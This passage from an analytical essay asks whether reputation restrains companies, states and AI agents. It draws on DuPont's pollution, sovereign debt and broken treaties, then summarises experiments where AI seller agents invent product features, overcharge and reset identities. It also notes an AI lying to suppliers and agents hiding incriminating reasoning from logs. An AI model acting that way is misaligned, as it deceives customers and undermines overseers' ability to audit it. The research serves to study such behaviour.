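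A backlash can also cost a firm little. Shoppers may return after a few months, or may never have bought from the polluter directly. DuPont sold Teflon to other businesses rather than the public, so anyone who wanted to punish it had to work out which products contained its coating and persuade the sellers to use another.

Employees can do more damage, because they know things that outsiders don't. Bilott learned of PFOA only because 3M announced that it would stop making the chemical, and 3M did so because one of its employees had reported concerns to the regulator. DuPont's employees knew much the same things, and some objected inside the company, but none of them went to the authorities. One said later that he hadn't been willing to go against the employer whose paycheck supported his family.

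### Companies and AI agents

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 essay that the ruthless AI many people fear closely resembles a company pursuing profit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, disputes the comparison because no company's abilities come close to those of a superintelligence. That difference hardly matters for the AI agents that run shops today. A more important difference is that a company consists of people, who can refuse an order or testify about it.

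Many people at DuPont gave some weight to the neighbours' health, but this barely changed the company's decisions. One of them, an in-house lawyer who taught others not to leave written evidence, complained in emails that the company would rather "save some money" than do what was right.

Still, every employee who knows a secret is a risk to the company. Suppose 50 people know about the pollution, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is about 39%. If 50 copies of the same AI model do the work instead, and all reason alike, the chance may stay close to 1%. DuPont's employees were not independent either, since many relied on the company for work in a small town, which may be why they stayed silent for so long.

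An AI agent has no family to support, so it lacks the most obvious reason to stay silent. If its developer trained it to report serious harm, all 50 copies might do so. But an operator who wants secrecy will choose a model like the ones that suppressed a whistleblower's evidence to protect a company's profits.

AI agents may leave better evidence than people do, because they work in text and their operators can store every message and much of their reasoning. Andon Labs used such records to establish that Claude Opus 5.5 had lied to suppliers. A court with similar records would not have to rely on a manager's memory of a meeting decades earlier.

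But somebody has to keep the records. DuPont responded to the risk of lawsuits by writing less down, and Shapira and Zingales warn that higher penalties can make companies try harder to hide evidence. An operator could delete an agent's logs every week. The agent might also learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning if training penalises it for writing them down.

Suing an agent that owns nothing would be pointless, so victims have to sue the company that uses it. That company can lose as much in court as it would if people did the work, but it has fewer employees who might refuse to do harmful work or report it. Shapira and Zingales propose paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty in pollution cases, and they guess that a reward of tens of millions of dollars would have persuaded someone at DuPont to come forward. The reward works only if an employee knows about the harm,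 and a company could give its agents the work it wants to hide from employees.

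## How do states weigh reputation against gain?

A bank that lends to a foreign government has weaker legal remedies than a customer who sues a company for cheating. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, explain that courts in the bank's own country often refuse to hear such a case, and that a bank that wins still has to find something to seize. Creditors' governments rarely used soldiers to collect debts even before 1929, and by the 1930s the United States had rejected doing so. Because states have no authority above them, they have to rely on reputation more than companies do. They also differ enormously in power, so their history shows whether a state keeps its promises when it has little to fear from the other side.

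### Why would a government repay?

Sovereign debt, the money governments owe, is the clearest test because a loan contract specifies exactly what the government promised. Eaton and Gersovitz argue that governments repay so they can borrow again.

Suppose a country's only income is its harvest, which earns $120 million in good years and $80 million in bad ones, and the two alternate. It borrows $20 million in each bad year and repays $22 million in the next good year, so it can spend $100 million in bad years and $98 million in good ones. If it refuses to repay, nobody lends to it again, and its spending goes back to swinging between $120 million and $80 million. Avoiding those swings is well worth $2 million in interest.

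The threat of exclusion from future loans supports only limited debt. A larger loan makes default more tempting without making exclusion worse, so lenders cap lending at the point where the two balance. The threat also works only on a country that expects to need more loans. Eaton and Gersovitz point out that a fast-growing country may have less reason to repay, since it may never need to borrow again.

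Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argue in *Sovereign Debt* that reputation alone can't support lending to small countries. Their argument depends on a defaulter being able to deposit its money abroad. In the example, the country refuses to repay in a good year and keeps the $22 million. It spends $2 million and deposits $20 million in a foreign bank at 10% interest. In the next bad year it withdraws $22 million, and in the good year after that it deposits another $20 million.

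| Spending, $ million | Good year | Bad year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borrows and repays | 98 | 100 |
| Defaults once, then saves | 100 | 102 |

The country is $2 million better off every year from then on, and it never needs another loan.

Real harvests don't alternate so neatly, and one deposit won't cover three bad years in a row. But the country could buy insurance that pays out when the harvest fails. An insurer that is paid in cash up front doesn't need to trust the country, and the companion paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, suggests that only the angry banks would have a reason to refuse to insure it.

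In general, lenders can't keep promising a country more new money than they ask it to repay, because its debt would grow without limit. So its debt must peak at some point, after which the country expects to pay lenders more than it receives from them. It would then do better to default and spend the repayments on insurance. Lenders who foresee this keep the debt below that level, but then the debt peaks at a lower level and the same reasoning applies, so in the end they lend nothing. In the deterrence condition, H − L is zero or less, because the country can buy elsewhere whatever the lenders' trust used to provide.

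Eaton and Gersovitz had partly anticipated this. They thought creditors might confiscate a defaulter's foreign deposits, leaving it with assets such as gold that earn no interest. Gold would be enough in the example, since the country could still spend $100 million every year. But if harvests are uncertain, a hoard large enough for a long famine sits unused most of the time, so losing access to foreign banks and insurers does harm the country. In that case, the country repays mainly because it fears seizure rather than to protect its reputation. Bulow and Rogoff also conclude that lenders depend on direct sanctions.

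Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, reply that a government has many other relationships that depend on trust. If a default makes its partners in all of these relationships trust it less, the combined loss can be large enough to make repayment worthwhile. Their argument holds only if distrust spreads from lenders to these other partners.

### What default costs

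Tomz, a political scientist, studied three centuries of lending in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), using bond prices from as early as 1770. He found that investors offered worse terms to governments with no record than to those that had been repaying for years. *Debt Default and History*, a review of the book, describes Tomz's three types of borrower. "Stalwarts" always pay, "fair-weather" borrowers pay in good times but not always in bad ones, and "lemons" default in bad times and sometimes in good times.

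Lenders learn little from a default in a depression, because a lemon and a fair-weather borrower may both default then. At the end of 1935, 77% of the Latin American dollar loans held by Americans were in default, including all of Peru's and Chile's but only 24% of Argentina's. In Tomz's theory, a government's reputation changes when it does something investors didn't expect, so Argentina should have gained more by paying than Peru lost by defaulting.

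Most earlier studies found that default raised borrowing costs only slightly and briefly. Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, suspected this was because those studies treated all defaults alike. They calculated the haircut, the share of value that creditors lost, in each of the 180 debt restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010, and found an average of 37%.

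When Cruces and Trebesch treated all debt restructurings alike, they found that a country's interest rate was about 2.6 percentage points higher in the first year afterward and 1.5 points higher in the second, with no clear effect after that. The effect lasted much longer when they accounted for the size of the haircut, which is the share of the debt's value that lenders lost. A 40% haircut was associated with a rate 2.7 points higher in the first year and still about 1.3 points higher in the fourth and fifth. Countries that imposed haircuts below 30% regained access to credit markets after 2.3 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for those above 30%. Lenders may have been avoiding countries in desperate trouble, which would also have imposed the largest haircuts. The effect remained after controlling for economic conditions and credit ratings, but those controls can't completely rule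 out this explanation.

The higher interest rates don't seem to deter default much. A country that owes $100 billion and imposes a 40% haircut saves roughly $40 billion. Even paying an extra 2.7 percentage points on the remaining $60 billion for seven years would cost it only about $11 billion. Eaton and Gersovitz also argue that a higher rate can't deter a country that plans to default again, because it won't pay the higher rate either.

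Losing access to credit probably matters more. *Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) traced 54,881 loans and bonds from private foreign lenders to 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. About two thirds of defaulters borrowed again within a year, and the median wait was nine months. Earlier estimates put the wait at three to seven years, but they relied on national totals, in which repayments to old lenders can hide new loans.

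However, after a government defaulted, more than half of its lenders never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53% on average and by around 90% in the fourth year, the worst point, and took more than a decade to recover. Most of the new loans came from lenders that specialise in countries in distress. A government that has already lost its other lenders has less to lose by defaulting again, which may be why some countries default repeatedly.

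Lenders clearly remember defaults, but none of this shows that the typical government loses more by defaulting than it saves. In *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, Eberhardt (2021) compared four explanations for defaults between 1970 and 2015. Reputation and the effects of crises elsewhere mattered more than punishment or domestic politics, which fits poorly with Bulow and Rogoff's argument that reputation alone cannot sustain lending to governments.

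### A reputation for standing firm

Governments also worry about their reputation for resolve, the willingness to fight rather than give way. Leaders often defend a costly war by arguing that retreat would invite attacks elsewhere.

Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), doubted that it would. He studied the records of three crises before the First World War to see how leaders explained each other's conduct. He argued that people attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. When an enemy backs down, leaders are pleased, so they think circumstances forced it to and don't expect it to back down next time. When an ally backs down, they are disappointed, so the ally can get a reputation for weakness.

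Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) from what leaders said in private during the crises of the 1930s, the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis. The leaders judged threats mainly by the other side's military power and its stake in the dispute. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but American and British officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

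Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo objected in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation, because a state that everyone expects to fight may never be challenged and so never appear in the records of crises. They analysed a large dataset of military disputes and found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Those states might have been challenged because they were weak in ways the data don't capture, though the analysis allowed for differences in military power.

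The findings are compatible. A government choosing whom to challenge may have little evidence besides past conduct. Once a crisis starts, it can see which military forces are moving, so past conduct matters less.

### One reputation or several?

George Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has several reputations, one for each kind of partner and agreement. When a state breaks an agreement, others ask why, and they trust it less in agreements that the same cause would affect and that it values no more than the one it broke. For example, a government that ignores a fishing quota to keep fishermen's votes may still be a reliable military ally.

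If Downs and Jones are right, Kehoe and Cole's reply is much weaker, because a default would do little damage outside lending. Even within lending, some lenders who specialize in distressed borrowers still accept defaulters that bond investors refuse. A state can also cheat a weak partner with little harm to its reputation if strong partners conclude only that it breaks promises to the weak.

Reputation is even less likely to restrain a government from harming its own citizens, because foreign governments lose nothing directly. The victims, like the neighbours of a polluting factory, often have nothing to withhold. James Lebovic and Erik Voeten, in *The Cost of Shame* (2009), studied what happened to foreign aid after the UN Commission on Human Rights condemned a country. Loans from international institutions, especially the World Bank, fell considerably, but total aid given directly by other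 governments didn't change.

Lebovic and Voeten suggest that condemnation gave the World Bank political cover to do what it already wanted to do. A donor government that needs a country's military bases has a reason to keep paying. Powerful countries could also avoid condemnation. The Commission never adopted a resolution against China, whose delegates blocked most attempts with procedural motions. The study can't show how condemnation would have affected such a country, but China needed the World Bank less than a poor country did.

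### Treaties with Native American nations

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (If Anyone Builds It), uses colonial history to argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a bargain with humans. Europeans broke treaties with Native American nations once those nations could no longer resist, because the Europeans expected no later dealings in which breaking their word would hurt them.

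The taking of the Black Hills fits this description. In 1868, after two years of war, the United States promised the Lakota and their allies that the hills, in what is now South Dakota, would remain theirs. It also agreed to abandon three forts on a trail through their hunting grounds, and did so. In 1874, an expedition found gold in the hills. Under the treaty, three quarters of the adult men had to sign any sale of land. Only about a tenth signed, but Congress took the hills anyway in 1877.

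That same year, arbitrators ordered the United States to pay Britain $5.5 million for fishing rights off Canada and Newfoundland. Many Americans thought the sum outrageous, but the government paid in 1878. Meanwhile, investors were buying its new bonds at 4% interest. Breaking its promises to the Lakota evidently did little harm to American credit, as Downs and Jones would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the gold was worth far more than $5.5 million. Prejudice also mattered, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that moral feelings may not have applied to strangers.

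Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) gives a longer account of how power affected such promises. It describes how Native peoples and Europeans around the Great Lakes accommodated each other for generations while neither could simply give the other orders. This accommodation ended after the War of 1812, when Americans no longer needed Native peoples as allies or trading partners.

A strong state can also avoid breaking a treaty by imposing a new one. In 1835 the United States signed a treaty for the Cherokee Nation's land with a small group of Cherokees who had no authority to give it up. Three years later the army drove out most of the other Cherokees.

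The United States still keeps one promise it made in the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, but it broke another to build a dam. It signed the treaty when it feared that the Six Nations of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, would join a war against it in the Ohio country. It still sends them cloth every year under the treaty, which costs it a few thousand dollars. But the dam, built in the 1960s, flooded about 10,000 acres that the treaty had guaranteed to the Seneca, one of the six nations.

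### The East India Company and the princes

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Mir Jafar, a commander in Bengal whom the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, promised to make ruler. They correctly note that the Company itself was soon the effective ruler, but it did keep its promise. It put Mir Jafar on the throne in 1757, after he had betrayed the previous ruler, and removed him in 1760 when he fell behind on the enormous payments he had promised in return. It restored him in 1763 after quarrelling with his successor. In 1765, after Mir Jafar died, the Company took over the collection of Bengal's taxes.

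The treatment of the merchant Omichund is a clearer example of a broken promise. He helped to arrange the plot and threatened to reveal it unless he got a share of the treasure. Robert Clive, who led the Company's forces, had a false treaty drawn up that promised Omichund a share and carried a forged signature. After the victory Omichund was no longer useful, and he got nothing.

The historian Thomas Macaulay, who had served in the British government of India, wrote in 1840 that this was a blunder as well as a crime. He thought British power in India depended on people believing British promises, and he pointed out that Indians readily lent the government money at low interest. He had an obvious reason to flatter British rule, but his argument is sound within limits, since even a conqueror may need lenders and allies.

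In 1856 the Company annexed Awadh, a kingdom in northern India whose rulers had been its allies for decades and had lent it large sums. As with the Black Hills, everyone could see what had happened, so the chance of exposure in the deterrence condition was close to 1. The Company hardly needed the secrecy that had protected DuPont. As the gap in power grows, G rises because the stronger side can take more while losing less, and H − L usually falls because the stronger side needs less from the weaker one. Reputation can then fail to restrain the stronger side even though nobody is deceived.

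A great rebellion broke out the next year, with Awadh as one of its centres. Britain defeated it, took over the government from the Company and in 1858 promised to respect existing treaties with the remaining princes. Thomas Metcalf explains in *The Aftermath of Revolt* (1964) that loyal princes had helped contain the rebellion and the British now wanted them as allies. Britain still interfered in their states and deposed some of them, but it left most of the several hundred princely houses in place for almost ninety years. Their usefulness protected them, since Britain could have overpowered any of them.

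By 1947 Britain was leaving India and no longer needed the princes. Parliament declared that Britain's treaties with them would lapse, and the last viceroy pressed them to join India or Pakistan.

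## Do AI agents behave better when their reputation is at stake?

Companies and states have had centuries to learn how a bad reputation hurts them, but an AI agent that runs a shop usually has only its instructions and recent sales to go on. In Vending-Bench, cheating a customer may not reduce sales, so the simulation can't show how an agent would behave if cheating did reduce them. Several research groups have since built simulated markets in which agents have ratings or can warn each other about cheats.

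### Merchants that invent features

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had AI agents write product listings for an online marketplace. They used the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, and each agent sold the products of one brand. It saw its rivals' listings and some of its product's true features, and it could add further claims. The fabrication rate is the share of these added claims that the product's full record doesn't support. (A lucky guess doesn't count as fabrication.)

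The researchers told the agents to list only features that their product had. Under competitive pressure, the fabrication rate was still between 63% and 80%, depending on the model. They then tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a polite request, an appeal to ethics and a checklist. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a worse reputation helped much, and only with two of the four models. With that warning, the rate fell to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but was still 72% for Llama 3.3 and 81% for Gemma 3.

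These rates probably overstate how often an agent would lie for an operator who simply wanted accurate listings, because the instructions contradicted each other. One version made beating competitors on attractiveness the agent's "ONLY objective". Another said that leaving out any feature a top competitor lists would lose the sale. It also said "Ignore generic disclaimers", which an agent could easily take to mean the honesty instruction.

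The lies worked on AI shoppers. When choosing between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, Gemma picked the false one 80% of the time, and the other three models picked it at least 95% of the time. This was a reasonable choice because the shoppers couldn't check the claims, but it means honest merchants lose sales unless something penalizes lying.

### A penalty based on complaints

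A marketplace can't test whether every jacket is waterproof. It sees only complaints, and some of those are mistaken. The rule that Yang and colleagues designed lowers a seller's rating each round by

penalty = c × (1 + k × r) × max(0, D − t)

Here r is the seller's current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, so five stars is 1. D is the complaint rate and t is the rate the marketplace tolerates as noise. The number c sets the overall severity, and k sets how much harsher the rule is on sellers with high ratings. Yang and colleagues used k = 3.6 and t = 0.075.

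Suppose c is 0.5 and a four-star seller (r = 0.8) has a complaint rate of 17.5%. The penalty is 0.5 × 3.88 × 0.10 = 0.194, or about one star. A two-star seller with the same complaint rate loses about 0.6 of a star. An honest seller who gets 5% mistaken complaints loses nothing. Ratings also recover a little each round.

The rule is harsher on trusted sellers because their customers check less and so complain less. In the deterrence condition, p, the chance of exposure, falls as a seller's reputation improves, so the loss has to grow to compensate. Setting k to 3.6 amounts to assuming that a misled customer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest rating as about a five-star seller. The marketplace can't check this assumption because it never learns which customers were misled.

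The tolerance protects honest sellers, who kept all their sales under this rule but only 89% when the researchers removed the tolerance, and 91% under a severe flat penalty. But a liar who keeps complaints just below t also avoids the penalty. When the researchers told agents to try this, the agents misjudged how much they could lie. Between 47% and 77% of their added claims were false, and their ratings collapsed. A seller that judged it perfectly would mislead about 2.3% of buyers without any penalty, and a more capable agent might get closer to that.

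The rule can protect customers even from a seller that never reforms, because a low rating sends buyers elsewhere.

### Lying when it is free and when it costs sales

Yang and colleagues tested whether agents reform by running markets of 30 merchants for six rounds. In some markets, the penalty for lying applied. In others, the researchers kept ratings high whatever the agents claimed. Some agents received a short message in rounds after their rating had fallen, while others received a neutral message about organisation and wording at the same times.

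| Does lying lower the rating? | Message to the agent | Fabrication rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | Neutral | Within 4 percentage points of the starting point |
| Yes | Neutral | Hardly any further change |
| Yes | Your rating and sales fell after your last change | 17 to 62 points lower than with the neutral message and no penalty |

The penalty on its own barely changed what the agents did, although they could see their ratings and sales every round. They were told that sales depended on reputation and that leaving out an attractive feature would lose buyers, but not that false claims would damage their reputation. An agent that changes several claims at once, while its rivals change theirs, may not work out in six rounds which change lost it customers. When the instructions explained the connection, agents often reasoned that their claims had hurt their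 ratings, but their fabrication rate was still about 50%, compared with 6% to 31% for agents that got the message.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest, because the message doesn't mention honesty and the agents lied freely when there was no penalty. But besides reporting the fall, the message tells the agent that its last change is hurting it and adds, "Reverse that specific change this round." An agent that simply follows instructions would also drop its newest false claims. Yang and colleagues mention that a version of the message that appeared every round made agents honest even without a penalty for lying, so the words can have this effect on their own. The agents' explanations don't settle whether self-interest made them honest. Under the penalty, 62% to 80% of the explanations attributed a fall in ratings or sales to a claim the agent had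 added, but the message had just told the agents to look there.

For a marketplace, it may not matter much whether the agent understands such a message or just obeys it, because a merchant's operator who loses sales to bad ratings has a reason to install it either way. But the improvement lasted only as long as the message did. When the message appeared only in the round after a fall in ratings, agents went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered. A version that stayed for the rest of the run held fabrication at 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. All four models were old by the time of the study, and the complaints came from a formula rather than from customers, so newer agents with real reviews might make the connection themselves.

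### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

A car owner who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one was fine. Economists call such repairs credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word for what they need. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses car repair to explain three ways to cheat. A mechanic can under-treat by doing too little to fix the car, over-treat by replacing more parts than it needs, or overcharge by billing for work he hasn't done, such as changing a filter.

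A laboratory experiment with 936 participants tested how people behave in a market where one side knows more than the other. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated parts of that experiment with GPT-5.1 playing every seller and customer. In each market, four sellers competed for four customers over 16 rounds, and the researchers ran 15 markets for each set of conditions.

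Each customer had a big or small problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. A solved problem was worth $10 to the customer. The thorough treatment cost the seller $6 and solved either problem, while the cheap one cost $2 and solved only small ones. Customers saw each seller's prices for the two treatments and could either visit a seller or stay home and earn $1.60.

In half of these markets, customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, so a seller could build a reputation with each customer. Customers never learned how a seller had treated anyone else. In the other half, the researchers shuffled the sellers' names every round. The table gives the rate of each kind of cheating without reputation, then with it.

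| Sellers | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Overcharging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73% → 64% | 8% → 10% | 79% → 62% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated objective | 100% → 87% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 99% → 95% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% → 5% | 26% → 25% | 4% → 21% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% → 3% | 9% → 32% | 7% → 7% |

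Reputation hardly changed how the profit-motivated sellers behaved. They never over-treated, but only because the thorough treatment would have cost them another $4 and they could charge for it without providing it.

The table shows a jump in overcharging by sellers with no stated objective, but it counts only the customers who came. Every seller decided in advance how to treat all four customers. Across all those decisions, these sellers planned to overcharge about 2 percentage points less often when customers could recognise them.

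Adding a sentence about fairness to the sellers' instructions reduced under-treatment far more than reputation did, from 100% to between 2% and 5%. Raising w, the weight on harm, would have a similar effect. But an operator who wants profit has little reason to add that sentence, because in these markets fairness-motivated sellers earned less than profit-motivated ones, and those told to maximise the joint payoff lost money.

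### Buyers who keep coming back

Reputation had so little effect partly because the AI customers didn't punish cheats. A seller that gives everyone the cheap treatment solves half of the customers' problems, so a visit is worth $5 minus the price on average. Staying at home earns $1.60, so a customer should visit such a seller only if the price is at most $3.40. Customers facing profit-motivated sellers they could recognise still visited a seller 78% of the time, and paid $4.11 on average. They earned about $0.87 a round, little more than half of what they would have got by staying at home.

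The AI customers could tell when a seller had under-treated them, because they paid and got nothing in return. But Erlei and Meub find that the customers looked mainly at prices and came back once these were low enough. The customers crowded around the cheapest offer, so sellers with any customers served 2.7 on average, compared with about 1.5 in the human experiment.

That leaves honest sellers with little profit. Honest treatment costs a seller $4 on average, so at a price of $4.11 an honest seller earns 11 cents a customer and a cheat earns $2.11. An honest seller would have to charge something like Klein and Leffler's premium, and would lose customers who look only at prices. But the customers had no honest seller to switch to, since all the profit-motivated sellers under-treated, so they could punish a seller only by staying out of the market.

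Erlei and Meub also report that the four customers of profit-motivated sellers together earned $55 over 16 rounds with reputation and $160 without it. The gap seems to arise mostly because customers in the markets with reputation had large problems more often. The reported incomes imply that about 48% of visitors in those markets had small problems, compared with about 69% in the markets without reputation. Reputation itself probably didn't cause the gap, since the sellers gave every visitor the cheap treatment in both cases and charged similar prices.

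Reputation restrained people more than it restrained AI agents. People's overcharging fell by 17 percentage points and their under-treatment by 9, but reputation didn't make them honest, and Dulleck and colleagues found that it had little effect on the market's efficiency. Making sellers legally liable for solving the customer's problem helped far more. Liability also worked in Erlei and Meub's single-round markets, where every AI customer was willing to visit a seller once sellers were liable.

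The comparison between people and AI is limited because it covers only one model, and the human sellers also earned $1.60 if nobody came. The instructions called the players "Player A" and "Player B" and avoided moral language, so GPT-5.1 may have treated the task as a strategy game. It might have recognized fraud if the players had been described as a mechanic and a driver.

### What sellers say they would do, and what they do

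In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied cheating by AI sellers in a market where ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality item cost $4 to make and sold for $8, and a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller could cheat by advertising a low-quality item as high-quality and charging $8. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then give a thumbs up or down that other buyers would see after a delay.

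Every round, the researchers asked each seller two-choice questions about five weaknesses of rating systems. They kept the questions out of the sellers' memory so that answering wouldn't influence later decisions.

| Weakness | The answer that exploits it | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The market is about to close | Sell low quality in the final round | 100% |
| A seller can start again with a clean record | Reset the identity after many bad reviews | 63% |
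| New sellers have no record yet | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing | 43% |
| A good rating is useful later | Cut prices to gain one quickly | 23% |
| Ratings appear late | Act dishonestly until they appear | 16% |

The unanimous answer about the final round is what the theory of end-of-game cheating predicts for a selfish seller. Lei and colleagues take the differences between the other answers as a sign that agents exploit the most profitable weaknesses. But the wording of the questions could explain much of this. The question about late ratings describes the exploitative choice as dishonest, while the question about the final round describes it only as maximising profit. Cutting prices to win good reviews isn't cheating, and sellers in this market couldn't set their prices. In the question about resetting an identity, all the sellers were told that they had committed fraud and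 collected many bad reviews, whether or not they had.

The sellers did cheat, but much less than their answers suggest. They advertised 26% of their items falsely and reset their identities about 11 times in each ten-round run. In the runs that Lei and colleagues used for a comparison with warranties, false listings made up only 13% of sales. From the second round on, the ten sellers together made about 10 to 13 low-quality items a round, including honestly labelled ones. If they had all cheated as much as they could afford to in the final round, they would have made 90 low-quality items.

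Cheating would also have been more profitable in every other round. A seller's budget of $18 bought either nine low-quality items, which earned $54 if falsely advertised, or four high-quality ones, which earned $16. Bad ratings didn't reduce a seller's sales, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer. The sellers couldn't have known this, because their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. Their restraint could therefore come from trying to avoid a penalty that didn't exist, from honesty learned in training, or from poor arithmetic. Poor arithmetic is plausible because together they earned $1,234 per run, less than the $1,600 they would have made if each had sold only four honestly advertised high-quality items per round.

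### What a warranty adds

Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a warranty. A seller who claimed high quality staked $8 on the claim, and a buyer could challenge it for $1. If the claim was false, the buyer got the stake, so a seller who had made $6 from the sale ended up losing $2. If p is the chance of a challenge, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale whenever p is above 25%. Because the stake is a deposit, the warranty deters cheating just as well in the last round.

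| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False high-quality items sold | 46 | 14 |
| True high-quality items sold | 216 | 365 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The stake can't fully explain the improvement. Sellers didn't have to offer a warranty, and buyers bought everything either way, so a seller cheating for profit would have made its false claims without a warranty and kept the $6. The instructions in the warranty market also discussed honest and misleading advertising at some length, which may have made sellers more careful.

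In further runs, the researchers posted bad news to the sellers, such as a price war, rising platform fees or a loan payment they couldn't meet. With ratings alone, sellers made 7 to 10 false sales per run. Warranties cut this to none with rising fees and to 1 with the loan payment, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 in the price war. Oddly, sellers under pressure made fewer false sales than sellers in the market without it, who made 46. They could also talk to each other, so it's unclear what made the difference. With five runs of each kind, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

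### Gossip among agents

A rating system needs someone to run it, but people also punish cheats by talking about them. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do the same in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In their basic game, one agent can give up something so that another gains more. The two never meet again, and each then plays the opposite role with someone new. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to help only if refusing would make strangers refuse to help it.

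Suppose helping costs $1 and is worth $5 to the agent that receives it. An agent that helps pays $1 now and can expect $5 next time, so helping is worthwhile if its discount factor is at least 0.2. This incentive exists only if the others hear about refusals and the game has no known end. Even then, if everyone expects everyone else to refuse, refusing remains the best choice.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether AI agents help each other more when they can gossip. Without gossip, Llama 4 Maverick and the chat version of DeepSeek V3.1 never helped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time, and GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time. The researchers then let each agent that had been given or refused help post a public message about the other agent. This gossip consistently increased cooperation across eight models. Agents gradually stopped helping those that persistently refused to help others,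 and they checked messages against their own experience, which limited the damage from false ones. A simple good-or-bad mark couldn't fully replace the messages, which also convey what conduct the group expects.

Other designs make gossip more private. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), each agent decides after an interaction whether to gossip about its partner, and picks a listener from its own records of earlier interactions. If an agent cheats, its next partner might therefore not hear about it.

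Zhu and colleagues also compared models that reason at length before acting with ordinary chat models. The reasoning models helped when their reputation made it worthwhile and stopped when it didn't, while chat models often helped even when they had nothing to gain. Yang and colleagues' merchants went back to lying once their ratings recovered, and every seller that Lei and colleagues questioned would have sold low quality in a final round. In these markets, reputation improved conduct mainly when agents expected bad conduct to hurt them and connected that harm with what they had done. Better reasoning should help an agent see that connection, but also notice when bad conduct would no longer hurt it. GPT-4o's sellers showed some honesty even when cheating would have been more profitable, but some of that honesty may have come from a failure to calculate, and more capable sellers might not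 repeat it.

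## Whose reputation suffers when an AI can be copied, renamed or replaced?

Suppose the shop never sends the $3.50 refund, and the customer tells everyone she knows. If a human shopkeeper had cheated her, that person's reputation would suffer. When an AI agent cheats her, her complaints could hurt the reputation of the running copy that ignored her emails, the model it is a copy of, the business that operates the shop, or the developer that trained the model.

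In the starting case for the deterrence condition, exposure cut the shop's monthly income from $100 to $20. Suppose the shop also pays the developer $10 a month in fees.

| Who gets the bad name | What it can lose | Who can change what happens next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The running copy | Nothing that it owns | The operator, by rewriting its instructions or switching it off |
| The model | Its place in the shop, if the operator picks another model | The developer, by training it differently |
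| The operator | $80 a month | The operator |
| The developer | $10 a month, if the operator switches | The developer |

The operator bears most of the loss, although the copy decided to withhold the refund. The copy has no income of its own, so it has a reason to avoid bad reviews only if its goal includes the shop's later income, as it does when the operator tells it to maximise the balance at the end of the year. An agent told to clear today's emails as cheaply as possible has no such reason, even if bad reviews eventually force the shop to close.

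Employees don't own the shop either, but one who is fired for cheating customers may struggle to find another job. An AI copy that the operator switches off doesn't need another job. The operator can start a new copy of the same model the same day, and unless someone tells it what happened, it will probably handle the next refund as the last copy did.

The operator can also escape the damage to its reputation. It can announce that it has replaced the AI, much as DuPont referred journalists to Chemours. If customers believe that the model was to blame, they come back, and only the developer bears the loss. Or the operator can reopen the shop under a new name, and if customers don't recognise it, no one's reputation suffers.

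### When a new name costs nothing

Customers who know that names are easy to change will be wary of every new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled a large group of players who meet at random and can change their names at any time. Cooperation can survive, but only if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation.

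Suppose an established seller earns $100 a month and can make an extra $150 by cheating, which customers always discover. If new sellers earn as much as established ones, it can cheat every month and change its name each time. So customers give new sellers only small orders, which earn them $50 a month and are too small to be worth cheating on. A seller that cheats and changes its name then earns $50 a month less until its new name is established. With a discount factor of 0.95, the present value of this loss is about $135 over three months and $176 over four, so it takes four months of small orders to deter cheating.

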